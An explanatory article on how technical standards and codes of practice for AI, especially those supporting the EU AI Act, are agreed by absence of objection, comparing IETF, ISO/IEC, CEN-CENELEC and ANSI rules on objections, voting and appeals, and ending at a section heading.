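# Consensus by absence of objection in AI standards and codes of practice

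## How AI standards and codes are agreed without a vote

In consensus by absence of objection, the chair of a meeting puts forward a proposal and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, or nobody maintains an objection, the chair declares the proposal agreed without a vote. Experts who draft technical standards for artificial intelligence settle much of their wording this way. Some of that wording then acquires legal effect in the European Union, so it matters whether the people who stayed silent agreed.

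### Voluntary texts with legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, so that different organisations can do it the same way. For example, a standard sets the dimensions of bank cards. EU law defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory".

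The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives some standards considerable weight. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives examples in its *AI Act* overview, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can have a loan. The Act states those duties in general terms, such as human oversight or good data quality, and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

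At the Commission's request, the standards bodies draft and adopt a text, which the Commission then checks against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From that day, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that the burden of disproving conformity then lies with the public authorities. A provider may still take another route, but must then show without the presumption that it complies. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials, that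 a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

So far, only one AI standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of high-risk providers. It covers governance, documentation and control of an AI system over its life cycle. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

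A code of practice is also voluntary and spells out how companies can meet legal duties, but it comes from a different process and carries less legal weight. The AI Act has one for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many uses, such as those behind chatbots. Under its Commitment 8, the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Another code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Signing a code does not bring a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards provide. The Commission had not yet requested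 any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated that month.

### The organisations

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical protocols on which the internet runs. Anyone may join its work, which happens mostly on public mailing lists, and people take part as individuals. The IETF decides by rough consensus, under which a group may proceed once it has addressed every objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied.

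The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish worldwide standards and share procedures. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Experts from those countries draft the standards in working groups, each led by a convenor.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, with CENELEC covering electrical matters. They also work through national representation. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act. Experts apply to join through a national standards body. European Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and do not draft. The Commission has described standardisation as a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based", whose technical content it has no power to dictate.

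The experts in a European standard's working group do not ordinarily vote on it, but national standards bodies do. They vote once at the public enquiry, when the draft is open for comment, and again at the formal vote, after the committee has handled the comments. By the time a national body votes, the experts have already chosen most of the wording.

The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, adopts most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. It took its decision on the latest amendment to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, thirteen days after the Parliament adopted its position (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council does not write standards, but it is relevant here because its members have formal votes yet often settle matters without contesting them, and because political scientists have studied its records closely.

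### Four ways to close a question

Under unanimity, every participant must agree, so any one of them can veto the text. In practice, many bodies let members abstain without blocking the text, which brings unanimity closer to consensus.

In a majority vote, each participant takes a side and the votes are counted. The threshold may be half of the votes cast, two thirds, or something more elaborate, but the count always includes the losing side.

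Consensus by absence of objection shifts the burden from a proposal's supporters, who need not declare their support, to its opponents. Opponents must state their objections and usually maintain them after someone has answered. The chair then judges whether the remaining objections are serious enough to prevent agreement.

The last way is for someone with authority over the text to invite comments, read them, and decide what to write. Participants have no veto and no vote. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to this than to consensus, since the independent experts who led the drafting took comments from a large number of participants and chose the wording themselves. These experts were also called "chairs", so their role is easily confused with that of a standards group's convenor, who is supposed to find out what the group agrees on.

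Real procedures mix these methods. A working group may agree on a clause because nobody objects, then send it to national bodies for a vote. An author may drop a sentence because one commenter threatened to walk out.

### The definition in ISO/IEC Guide 2

Standards bodies share a definition of consensus. ISO/IEC (2004) published it in Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardisation, and confirmed the guide in August 2024. The wording also appears in *consensus* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. It defines consensus as "general agreement", characterised by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also includes a process of "seeking to take into account the views of all parties concerned" and trying to "reconcile any conflicting arguments". A note adds that consensus "need not imply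 unanimity".

Nearly every phrase in the definition leaves something for the chair to judge. "General agreement" specifies no number, so nobody can tell from the definition alone whether agreement among half the participants is enough. Opposition must be "sustained", so an expert who objects once and then gives up, for whatever reason, has not prevented consensus. It must also concern "substantial issues", which excludes a dispute over a comma but would certainly include the choice between "shall" and "should" in a text with legal effect.

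The phrase "concerned interests" in Guide 2's definition means that objections are considered by group rather than by the number of people objecting. Three engineers from one large manufacturer might represent a single interest, and a lone delegate from a consumer organisation might represent an important one. The definition includes no test of importance, so the chair has to decide which interests are important, and that decision can determine the outcome.

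The Guide 2 definition also requires an effort to reconcile conflicting views. This is a duty about process, and a chair can fail in it even when nobody objects. A chair who reads out a clause at the end of a long meeting, waits two seconds and declares agreement has found no opposition but has hardly sought anyone's views. Consensus by absence of objection is therefore narrower than the Guide 2 definition, because it treats the part that is easiest to observe as sufficient. Some standards bodies warn their chairs against this. In guidance for The Open Group, an industry consortium that writes computing standards, Josey writes, "Do not interpret silence as agreement".

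Older wording leaned more towards active support. ISO (1976) defined a standard as a document based on the "consensus or general approval of all interests affected by it". The comparison with Guide 2's current definition of consensus is loose, because the 1976 text defines a standard, but approval by all interests is more demanding than the absence of sustained opposition from important ones.

### An example with twenty people

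Suppose 20 experts are discussing a clause that would require providers to test an AI system on data from every country where they sell it. Nine favour the clause. Three think it is a mistake but say nothing. Eight have no view, perhaps because they came for a different item on the agenda.

If the chair calls a vote and everyone votes sincerely, the minutes record 9 in favour, 3 against and 8 abstentions. The clause passes under a simple majority of votes cast, and under a two-thirds rule, since 9 of 12 is 75 per cent. It fails if the rule requires a majority of everyone present, which is 11 of 20. Under any of these rules, a later reader of the minutes knows that a quarter of those with an opinion were against.

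If the chair asks for objections instead, nobody speaks, and the minutes record that the group agreed. The text may be identical, but the three opponents have disappeared, and so have the eight who did not care. Quite different rooms would have produced the same minutes:

| In favour | Opposed but silent | No view | A vote would record | A call for objections records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 to 0 | Agreed |
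| 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 to 3, 8 abstentions | Agreed |
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 1 to 0, 19 abstentions | Agreed |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 to 10, 4 abstentions | Agreed |

In the last room the clause would have lost a vote.

How often a chair misses opposition depends on how willing opponents are to speak. If each of three opponents would speak up with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chair hears no objection with probability (1 − *p*)³. This is 12.5 per cent when *p* is one half and 51 per cent when *p* is one fifth. Opponents are unlikely to decide independently, because people watch each other, and one objection can embolden a second person or leave the first feeling isolated.

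Voting is not always better than seeking consensus. A show of hands is also public, so a nervous opponent may abstain. A vote also records objections without requiring anyone to answer them. If one of the three had spoken, a conscientious chair seeking consensus would have had to address the argument, while a chair with a 9 to 3 majority could have ignored it. Consensus can give a minority more power than a vote would if its members speak, but if they stay silent, they have no influence and the minutes do not record how many they were.

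### Legitimacy, speed and minority concerns

Legitimacy is one of three criteria for judging the practice. A text is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it as properly made. That depends on who could take part, whether the chair followed the group's own rules, and whether outsiders can check the process. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, lists consensus among the system's founding principles, along with transparency, openness and independence from special interests. A declared consensus that nobody can inspect would satisfy the principle of consensus at the expense of transparency.

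AI standards have taken a long time to go from the start of work to a text people can use. The Commission's first request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, but the first citation in the Official Journal came about eighteen months after that. The European Parliament briefing links the late standards to the decision to postpone the high-risk rules, which will now apply from December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, from August 2028. It is unclear from these dates how much of the delay came from seeking consensus and how much from a difficult subject or a late start. The Commission counts slow standard-setting in general among the ten biggest barriers in the EU's single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one, as Adach reported in *Revision of Standardisation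 Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

When only a few members of a group hold an objection, the group may change the text to meet it, answer it with reasons, or note it and proceed regardless. The group may also never hear it. A minority in the room may represent many people outside it, since one consumer delegate may speak for a very large public. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, accepts that standards should arrive on time but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. The worry is reasonable, since listening to objections takes time and a chair in a hurry can save some by not inviting them. But if a group ignores an objection early, it may face the same objection at the public enquiry, when changing the text takes more work.

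### Why the evidence is thin

A procedure that does not record dissent leaves little evidence of it. The minutes would probably read "agreed" whether everyone was content or a third of the room was unhappy but too tired to object, so even a large number of such minutes cannot distinguish the two cases. Hidden dissent is disagreement that existed during a negotiation but does not appear in the official record of the decision. Finding it requires independent evidence of what people thought before the chair declared agreement.

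Even the minutes of AI standards meetings are hard to obtain. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that the minutes of the JTC 21 working group are not public. The campaign group had already asked the Commission for them, and the responsible department replied that it "does not receive agendas and minutes directly", although its officials attend the meetings. In November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration, and two days later published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing the minutes would help outsiders see who attended and what they discussed, but it would not show objections that nobody voiced.

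Researchers have found partial ways to study disagreement that a consensus decision does not record. In a laboratory, they can ask participants for their opinions first and then observe what happens to those opinions under different decision rules. In the Council, they can compare governments' negotiating positions with the recorded result, and in the IETF they can read the mailing list arguments. Elsewhere they rely on interviews, surveys and the papers from formal disputes. Those papers are a biased source because they cover only cases where somebody was angry enough to complain, and leave out experts who disagreed but said nothing.

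## What the rulebooks let a chair declare

How much disagreement a declared consensus can hide depends first on the rules that bind the chair. They must settle who proposes a text, how people object to it, who judges the objections, what is recorded and who can appeal. The IETF has written at length about how a chair should judge objections. ISO, IEC and the European bodies rely more on a later vote by national standards bodies. A US rule requires standards developers to answer objectors in writing.

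### The chair's call in the IETF

The IETF publishes its standards and procedures in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. *Working Group Guidelines* (Bradner, 1998), published as RFC 2418, sets out the procedure for working groups. A document editor, usually not the chair, writes up the group's decisions. For a hard problem, a few participants may form a design team, which can meet in private and bring back a proposal. The whole group then approves, changes or rejects it.

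Section 3.3 of RFC 2418 leaves the chair to determine whether the group has reached rough consensus. The chair can use a show of hands, humming or any other method the group accepts. In general the "dominant view" prevails, although neither volume nor persistence makes a view dominant. The section states that 51 per cent of a group is not rough consensus and that 99 per cent is "better than rough", but it gives the chair no guidance about the percentages in between.

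Much of the work happens by email. If a meeting decides something that the mailing list has not discussed, or departs significantly from what the list agreed earlier, the decision must go to the list for review. People who could not travel can then respond, though they may have little effect. In Bradner's example, 100 people attend the meeting and a few on the list disagree with its conclusion. The chair should then regard the consensus as verified, after giving readers of the list enough time to consider any objections. Bradner considers two weeks normally enough.

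Consensus is harder for the chair to judge when the whole discussion takes place on the mailing list, because most subscribers never post. According to Bradner, the most common method is for the chair to state the consensus as he or she sees it and ask for comments, which is a written form of consensus by absence of objection. If only three of 400 subscribers reply, the chair has to guess what the other 397 think, and RFC 2418 leaves the method to the chair.

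The chair can also reject or defer a contribution on any of four grounds: the group has already resolved the topic and the information is not new, the information is new but of minor importance to a settled decision, the group has not yet opened the topic, or the topic is outside the group's charter. Without a power like this, a group would struggle to finish its work. But people who disagree about an argument will often disagree about whether it is minor, so a chair who mistakes a good objection for a minor one can reject or defer it before the group has considered it.

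### "Can anyone not live with it?"

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) describes how a chair should use this discretion. It is informational and changes no procedure. The IETF community reached rough consensus that its principles were at least approximately right, while accepting that many practices at the time did not follow them.

In one of Resnick's examples, a chair asks a mailing list whether everyone is OK with format A. Several people object for technical reasons. The chair asks the same about format B, gets even more objections, and concludes that the group has deadlocked. Resnick thinks the chair should have asked, "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then asked the objectors for their reasons. Engineering choices involve trade-offs, so some people will nearly always prefer another option.

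People who merely prefer B have little reason to answer that question, so the chair hears mainly from those who think A cannot work. The group can then examine their objections. It may agree and change course, or persuade the objectors that the problem can be solved or is only a matter of taste.

The new question saves time, but it also changes what silence means. Silence after "Is everyone OK with A?" probably means that people find A acceptable. After "Can anyone not live with A?", it means only that nobody thought A bad enough to oppose, or that anyone who did was unwilling to say so. Two chairs could therefore put the same text to the same group and report different amounts of opposition. If the minutes recorded only "agreed", a later reader could not tell which question the group had heard.

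Resnick counts "I can live with it" as real agreement when the person is satisfied that the group has made a reasonable choice. Someone who still thinks the proposal is deeply flawed but has no energy left to argue might say, in Resnick's example, "Forget it, do what you want", and a chair might easily take that for assent. RFC 7282 calls this capitulation, and the objection remains open. Resnick also rejects horse-trading, in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal and the group adopts both proposals with their problems. In all these cases the group still has to answer the technical point, even if the person who raised it no longer wants to discuss it or has stopped taking part.

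The test in RFC 7282 is much stricter than consensus by absence of objection. Resnick also wants evidence of support, since a proposal met with no objections and complete apathy has no useful consensus behind it. But a chair can follow up only objections that someone has raised at least once, so the group can't address a concern that an expert never mentions.

### Answering an objection without accepting it

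Rough consensus requires a group to address every objection, but not to accommodate every one. A group accommodates an objection when it changes the text to satisfy the objector, and addresses one when it considers the point properly and answers it, whether or not the text changes.

Suppose an objector says that protocol Y is cleaner than protocol X and easier to program. Someone replies that many participants already have code similar to X, and that an untested protocol might stop different products from working together. Even if the objector is not persuaded, the chair can declare rough consensus after finding that the group has truly considered the objection and thinks the trade-off is worth making.

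Before declaring consensus despite an objection, the chair must check that the group took the objection seriously and thought through what would happen if it left the text alone. The chair must also check that the result meets the technical requirements of the work, which may mean looking them up in the group's charter or discussing them with other experts. Even if many people say the objection is invalid, somebody has to give a reason. The objector should also get a reasoned explanation of why the group is not making the change.

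So a minority in the IETF can expect an answer to its objections, though it has no veto. The value of that answer depends heavily on the chair, who needs enough technical knowledge to recognize when a confident reply evades the objection.

### Humming

In some meetings an IETF chair asks those in favour of an option to hum, and then those against it. According to Resnick, some chairs had begun to treat this as a secret ballot, declaring rough consensus for whichever option got the loudest hum.

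Resnick sees the hum as a way for a chair to decide which option to discuss first. If option A gets much more support than option B, the chair might begin by asking the people who dislike A what is wrong with it. The group may then discover a fatal flaw in A and turn to B. A few loud hums for A and many half-hearted ones for B might mean that some people see serious problems with B, while B's supporters could easily accept A, so the chair may do better to start with A, even though it is less popular. When the hums are even, the chair can start with either option, and some groups have tossed a coin to choose.

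A show of hands would give the chair much the same information and also show who holds which view. Resnick prefers the hum in a meeting mainly because it does not produce a number, so inexperienced participants are less likely to think they have voted. But some people hum more loudly than others, some hum along with the crowd, and the wording and order of the questions can have "huge effects on the outcome".

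Resnick also worries about polls taken when the chair already believes the group agrees, because people with concerns may keep quiet once they have heard how large the majority is. Resnick suggests that the chair instead announce what the consensus appears to be and ask whether anybody has concerns or objections. This is meant to protect the minority by letting them object before they hear from the majority. It may work less well when the chair is respected, because the group has just heard the chair's view of the consensus. Resnick bases this advice on long experience of the IETF, not on a test of the two methods.

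### One hundred people against five

Resnick illustrates the difference from voting with two cases. In one, nearly all of a working group's more than 100 active participants want to go ahead with a protocol. A few people point out that the protocol will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. Nobody on the mailing list answers them. The chair then issues a last call, which is a final request for comments before a document leaves the group, and 100 people reply that the document is ready. There is still no rough consensus, because nobody has dealt with the congestion problem.

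In the other case, half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group. One of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on that person's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm also runs acceptably on that hardware and that a new one carries more risk. The chair declares rough consensus to keep the existing algorithm. The objector then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages supporting the new one. The chair asks each of them for any further information, and nobody replies. The chair may still find rough consensus for the existing algorithm, even though about five people support it and 100 oppose it.

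In both cases the side that gives no reasons loses, however large it is. This rule guards against vote stuffing, which would otherwise be easy in an organisation that has no members and lets anyone join a mailing list. It also places great trust in the chair. Resnick calls the case of five against 100 the most controversial part of the argument, and thinks an appeal against such a decision would be very hard to judge. The rule applies even when the 100 newcomers are knowledgeable engineers, although the chair then has more reason to doubt that the group has really answered them.

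These cases do not fit easily with RFC 2418, which lets a chair treat consensus as verified when 100 people in a meeting outnumber a few dissenters on the mailing list. A chair following Resnick would first need to know whether the dissenters had raised an issue that the meeting had not answered.

### From votes in practice to a new rulebook

Resnick wrote RFC 7282 as both a complaint and a guide. Resnick thought that more and more of the IETF's actions had become "indistinguishable from voting", and that groups often let the majority win without considering minority concerns. Chairs would end a discussion by asking who was for A and who was for B, and describe this as a consensus call. Participants asked why a question remained open after a hum. Others left working groups believing that consensus had produced a bad document full of concessions to everyone's pet peeves. Resnick blamed a misunderstanding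 of the procedure, and noted that many chairs had little experience of leading large groups of volunteers. RFC 7282 gives no figures for how common these problems were.

The IETF is revising the rules. The effort began in August 2024 and aims to make the foundational documents "match reality", according to *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026). In July 2026, the successor to RFC 2418 was still a working group draft and the successor to the appeal rules had reached last call within the group, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page.

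*IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures*, a draft by Salz and colleagues (2026), leaves out Bradner's sentence about 51 and 99 per cent. According to the minutes of a meeting on 23 July (IETF, 2026), Colin Perkins called the numbers technically incorrect, since even a 99 per cent majority cannot override an unresolved valid technical objection. Two other participants supported the deletion because "rules lawyers" often used the sentence to the detriment of the process. The group agreed to keep it out. But the draft still says that the dominant view prevails, and it keeps Bradner's example of 100 people in a meeting.

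*Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) would replace all of section 3.3. It is an individual proposal from August 2026 and has no formal standing in the IETF. It drops the "dominant view" wording on the ground that practice has diverged from it. Under the proposal, a chair would have to establish that the decision is within the group's authority, that it has substantial support among those who engaged with the question, and that the group has addressed all objections. A chair should not judge the consensus on a document he or she wrote.

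Nottingham and Resnick also write that the chair can take silence as assent if nobody has contested the proposal and people had adequate notice and time to respond. If views have conflicted, silence is not enough, because "an objection is not withdrawn by failing to repeat it", and the chair has to ask those who disagreed whether they can live with the outcome. Repeating the same call until the objectors tire does not produce consensus either.

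The proposal, however, looks less strict than RFC 7282 about objectors who give up. Nottingham and Resnick treat an objection as addressed if the objector withdraws it "or declines to press it further", even if the text has not changed. Resnick's 2014 RFC would have kept the objection open if the person had simply given up. A chair applying the new wording would need to find out why someone had stopped objecting, but the proposal does not clearly require that.

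The proposal is stricter about records. A chair who overrides an objection that the group has fully considered must give the reasoning in the declaration, and must also name the alternatives if the objection was sound but outweighed. The chair does not have to do this for objections set aside without discussion, for example as off-topic or already answered. A chair who wrongly dismisses an objection in that way would therefore have to explain less to the objector than one who overrides it after a long debate.

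### Appeals and records in the IETF

*The Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026; Bradner, 1996) lets anyone who disagrees with a working group's recommendation challenge it, whether or not they took part in the group. The challenge can be made on the grounds that the group did not adequately consider the person's views, or that it made a technical error that puts the quality of its work in significant jeopardy.

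The complaint goes first to the chair, who often made the decision in dispute. If that fails, it goes to an area director, who oversees several related working groups, and then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the body of area directors that approves IETF standards. The next appeal is to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), whose decision is final on both procedure and technical merit. Only someone who claims that the procedures themselves fail to protect people's rights can appeal further, to the trustees of the Internet Society.

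An appellant must appeal within two months of the decision becoming public and, according to the IAB's *Appeals* page, must name a preferred remedy. The bodies that hear appeals have no fixed deadline, because Bradner preferred to leave room for genuine technical agreement. If the IAB upholds a complaint about the IESG, it can annul the decision and restore the earlier situation, but it cannot decide in the IESG's place.

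Appeals now have to meet more formal requirements. An October 2025 statement from the IESG (2025) requires each appeal to identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought, and to avoid speculation about people's intentions. The IESG will not process any part of an appeal that contains a legal claim, and refers the complainant to the IETF's legal office instead. The appellant may submit a corrected version until the original deadline or for 14 days after the IESG's response, whichever is later, and can appeal against a refusal to process. An experienced participant can probably meet these requirements easily, but they are more of an obstacle for a newcomer with a good technical point and a grievance about the chair's motives. Salz and Bradner's (2026) draft successor to RFC 2026 keeps a chapter on conflict resolution and appeals.

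RFC 2026 also requires a public record that includes minutes, mailing list archives and all written contributions. This gives the IETF an advantage over most standards bodies, because an outsider can look up an objection years later and see whether anyone answered it. However, participants at the July 2026 meeting noted that RFC 2026 does not require all discussion to be public, so an agreement reached in a corridor may go unrecorded. According to a note in the minutes of that meeting, AI drafted them and the chairs and participants reviewed and updated them.

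### Sustained opposition in ISO and IEC

The rules that ISO and IEC share are closer to those behind the European AI standards. ISO/IEC (2026) issued the 21st edition of these rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, this year. In May, ISO (2026) announced that a single aligned edition would replace that text on 5 October, along with the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. JTC 1 is the two organizations' joint committee on information technology, and it includes the international AI committee.

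The basic arrangement predates these changes. Experts in a working group take part in a personal capacity, even though national standards bodies appoint them. Once the convenor judges that the experts have reached consensus, the text goes to a committee of national bodies and later to a ballot.

Under the Directives as they stood in 2024, opposition was sustained only if it was expressed at a minuted meeting, maintained by an important part of the concerned interests, and incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leadership decided case by case which interests counted. If it found that the opposition did not come from an important interest, it noted the objection in the record and carried on.

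If the leadership found sustained opposition, it had to try in good faith to resolve it. If that failed, it could record the opposition and continue, because the Directives stated that sustained opposition was not a right of veto and made the leadership solely responsible for assessing whether the group had reached consensus. A complaint made in private conversation, or in a message that never reached the minutes, did not count as sustained opposition.

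Nottingham and Resnick think the IETF can decide over an objection that is both maintained and well founded if the alternatives are worse, whereas a body applying the ISO/IEC definition would find no consensus. Their reading fits the definition taken alone. But the 2024 Directives' guidance to committee leaders narrowed the difference considerably, because it also let work continue over opposition that the leadership had tried and failed to resolve.

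The larger difference is in whose objection matters. An IETF chair should ask whether an argument is sound, regardless of who made it. An ISO chair must also ask whether the person speaks for an important interest. This could disadvantage an expert who has found a real mistake but represents no such interest.

### What the national vote catches

Sustained opposition is a concept only for meetings. Once national bodies vote, the result depends on the count. Under the 2024 Directives, a draft international standard passed if at least two thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members were in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast were negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons did not count.

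Suppose that 40 national bodies take part, all of them participating members. Twenty-four vote for the draft, 11 vote against and five abstain. Whether the draft passes depends on how many of the 11 explain themselves:

| | Eight of the 11 give technical reasons | All 11 give technical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 24 | 24 |
| Negative votes that count | 8 | 11 |
| Total that counts | 32 | 35 |
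| Share in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | 75% | 68.6% |
| Share against (at most 25% allowed) | 25% | 31.4% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

In the first column, the draft passes despite technical objections from eight national bodies, because three other opponents did not give their reasons in writing. In the second column, support is still above two thirds, but the 11 opponents can block the draft. Blocking takes a quarter of the votes, so a single country with a strong objection has to find allies.

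CEN and CENELEC count votes differently, under Part 2 of their Internal Regulations. In recent editions, a European standard needs at least 55 per cent of the votes cast, and the countries whose national bodies vote for it must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions do not count here either. If 34 national bodies vote, 19 votes in favour (55.9 per cent) meet the first condition, so a standard could pass with 15 bodies voting against it if their countries have no more than 35 per cent of the population. Those 15 bodies must still publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

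These ballots record opposition only by country. Each national body forms its position in a national committee, often also by consensus, and then casts one vote. If a third of a country's experts dislike a clause but do not object strongly enough to change the national position, the European result shows only the country's yes. Each vote also covers the whole document, so a national body that wants the standard but dislikes one clause has to decide whether to vote against the standard because of that clause.

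### Comments and written answers

National bodies can be more precise when they comment on a draft, because ISO and the European bodies use a standard table for comments. Each row gives the clause, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), the problem and the proposed new wording. The committee responds in the last column, and might accept the change, accept part of it or reject it. A national body can see what happened to each of its comments, though the response may be as short as "not accepted".

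At the enquiry stage, the committee can still rewrite the text. By the final vote, national bodies can in practice only choose between yes and no, and if the standard passes, ISO keeps the technical reasons for negative votes for the next revision. An expert who stays silent in the working group, expecting to raise a problem later, needs a national body willing to submit the comment while the committee can still rewrite the text.

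Appeals in ISO and IEC also go through national bodies. A participating member can challenge a committee's action if it believes the committee broke the rules, or acted against the interests of international trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. The appeal can go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the organisation's management board and its council. An individual expert cannot appeal directly and must persuade their national body to take up the complaint, whereas the IETF allows appeals even from someone outside the group.

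The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write American national standards, sets stricter rules for handling objections. Its *Essential Requirements* define consensus as substantial agreement among the interests that a standard directly and materially affects, which means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. If an objection made during public comment or with a vote concerns the proposal, the standards developer must try to resolve it, then tell the objector in writing how it was handled and why.

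If the objection remains unresolved, the developer must also tell the objector in writing about the right to appeal. It must report the objection to the people who vote on the standard, who can then change their votes. Voters who approved a clause without noticing a problem may therefore have to look at it again because of one outsider's objection.

Answering objections in writing takes time, and a standards developer may send a polite paragraph that does not address the objection. But a written reply makes a careless dismissal easier to prove, since the objector can show it to an appeal panel. An IETF objector may be able to find an equivalent answer in the mailing list archive, although nobody has to address it to that person. An expert who objects aloud in an ISO working group and then lets the matter drop may have nothing in writing. The ANSI rule covers only written objections, so it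 does not help people who never object.

### How chairs use their discretion

These texts cannot show how chairs apply them in practice. RFC 2418 permits a chair to post a conclusion and ask for comments, but the responses may depend on whether the chair posts it on a Monday morning or just before a holiday. The Directives require a good-faith effort to resolve sustained opposition, which might mean three weeks of redrafting or a five-minute conversation. A convenor may write the same sentence in the minutes whether they think an objection comes from an unimportant interest or find its argument weak.

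The IETF's documents suggest that written rules may not show how a group works in practice. In 2014 Resnick described chairs who counted hums even though the IETF officially rejects voting, and attributed this to misunderstanding and inexperience. Twelve years later the revision group was deleting a sentence because some participants had used it to win arguments about procedure. A written rule can therefore fail because chairs misunderstand it or because participants exploit its wording.

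## Theories of why people who disagree stay silent

Even a chair who follows every rule can deal only with objections that somebody raises. Social scientists have variously attributed people's silence to the decision rule, to what they stand to lose by speaking, and to what they believe about their colleagues. The theories differ on what should happen once one person objects, so researchers can test them.

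### Urfalino's rule of non-opposition

The French sociologist Urfalino (2014) argued in *The Rule of Non-Opposition* that much of what people call "decision by consensus" follows a rule of its own. In an interview by Novak, *Comment s’arrêtent les décisions collectives*, he described what amounts to a strict form of consensus by absence of objection, in which any objection, even a very discreet one, defeats the proposal and restarts the discussion.

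Non-opposition differs from voting because proposals come up one at a time instead of competing, and the group can decide without anyone knowing how many people favour the outcome. It also differs from unanimity, which in a group of 20 takes 20 expressions of support, while non-opposition may need only the proposer's.

People who treat the absence of objection as consensus often don't recognise that they are doing so. Members of the French commission that authorised medicines decided this way until about 2000 but thought of it as unanimity. The political scientists Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff spent a year attending the meetings of a Swiss political party, and about a third of the 200 or so decisions they observed fitted none of the categories they had prepared. So when committee members report that they "always agree unanimously", they may only mean that nobody objects.

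Urfalino thinks that voting emphasises approval, while non-opposition emphasises consent, which covers much more. Consent ranges from approval that a person doesn't care to voice to opposition they can't voice, for instance because they have no argument their colleagues would accept. In between are people with reservations, people who don't know what to think, and people happy to let others decide. *Between “Apparent Unanimity” and Majority Vote* (Pritzlaff-Scheele, 2017), a study of recordings of German committees, adds people who dislike part of a decision but don't think it's worth reopening.

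The full Latin form of the proverb "silence means consent", quoted in Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus, applies only to someone who ought to have spoken and was able to. On that reading, the silence of an expert who received the draft an hour before the meeting should count only as weak evidence of consent.

### Who can afford to object

In a majority vote, each person's vote usually has the same weight. Urfalino thinks non-opposition gives people unequal influence, and found that many who use it approve of this. Some members of the medicines commission were glad to have less influence than a colleague who specialised in the disease. In village assemblies described by anthropologists, people objected to voting because it would give an inexperienced youth as much weight as a wise elder.

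Giving specialists' views extra weight makes sense when the question is whether a drug works or a test is reliable. It is harder to justify when the question is how much risk the public should bear, because people can know how to measure an error rate without knowing what rate is acceptable. AI standards raise both kinds of question, sometimes in the same clause.

In *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, Krick (2017) disputes many researchers' assumption that anyone in a group that decides by consensus can block a proposal simply by objecting. In an expert committee, an objection has force only if the others accept its reasoning as valid. In the World Trade Organization, which also decides by consensus, a small country that objects alone may face pressure that only a large one could withstand for long.

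People who disagree may also stay silent because the group can often fall back on a majority vote. Krick argues that if the threat of a vote is real, nobody has a veto, because an objection only leads to a vote that the objector will lose. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened to veto the European Council's choice of Commission president. The leaders held a vote and approved the choice, with only Hungary's Viktor Orbán siding with Cameron.

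The fall-back is different in an ISO working group, because under the 2024 Directives the committee's leadership could proceed despite an unresolved objection. An expert who expected that might well have stayed silent because objecting seemed pointless.

### A simple model of objecting

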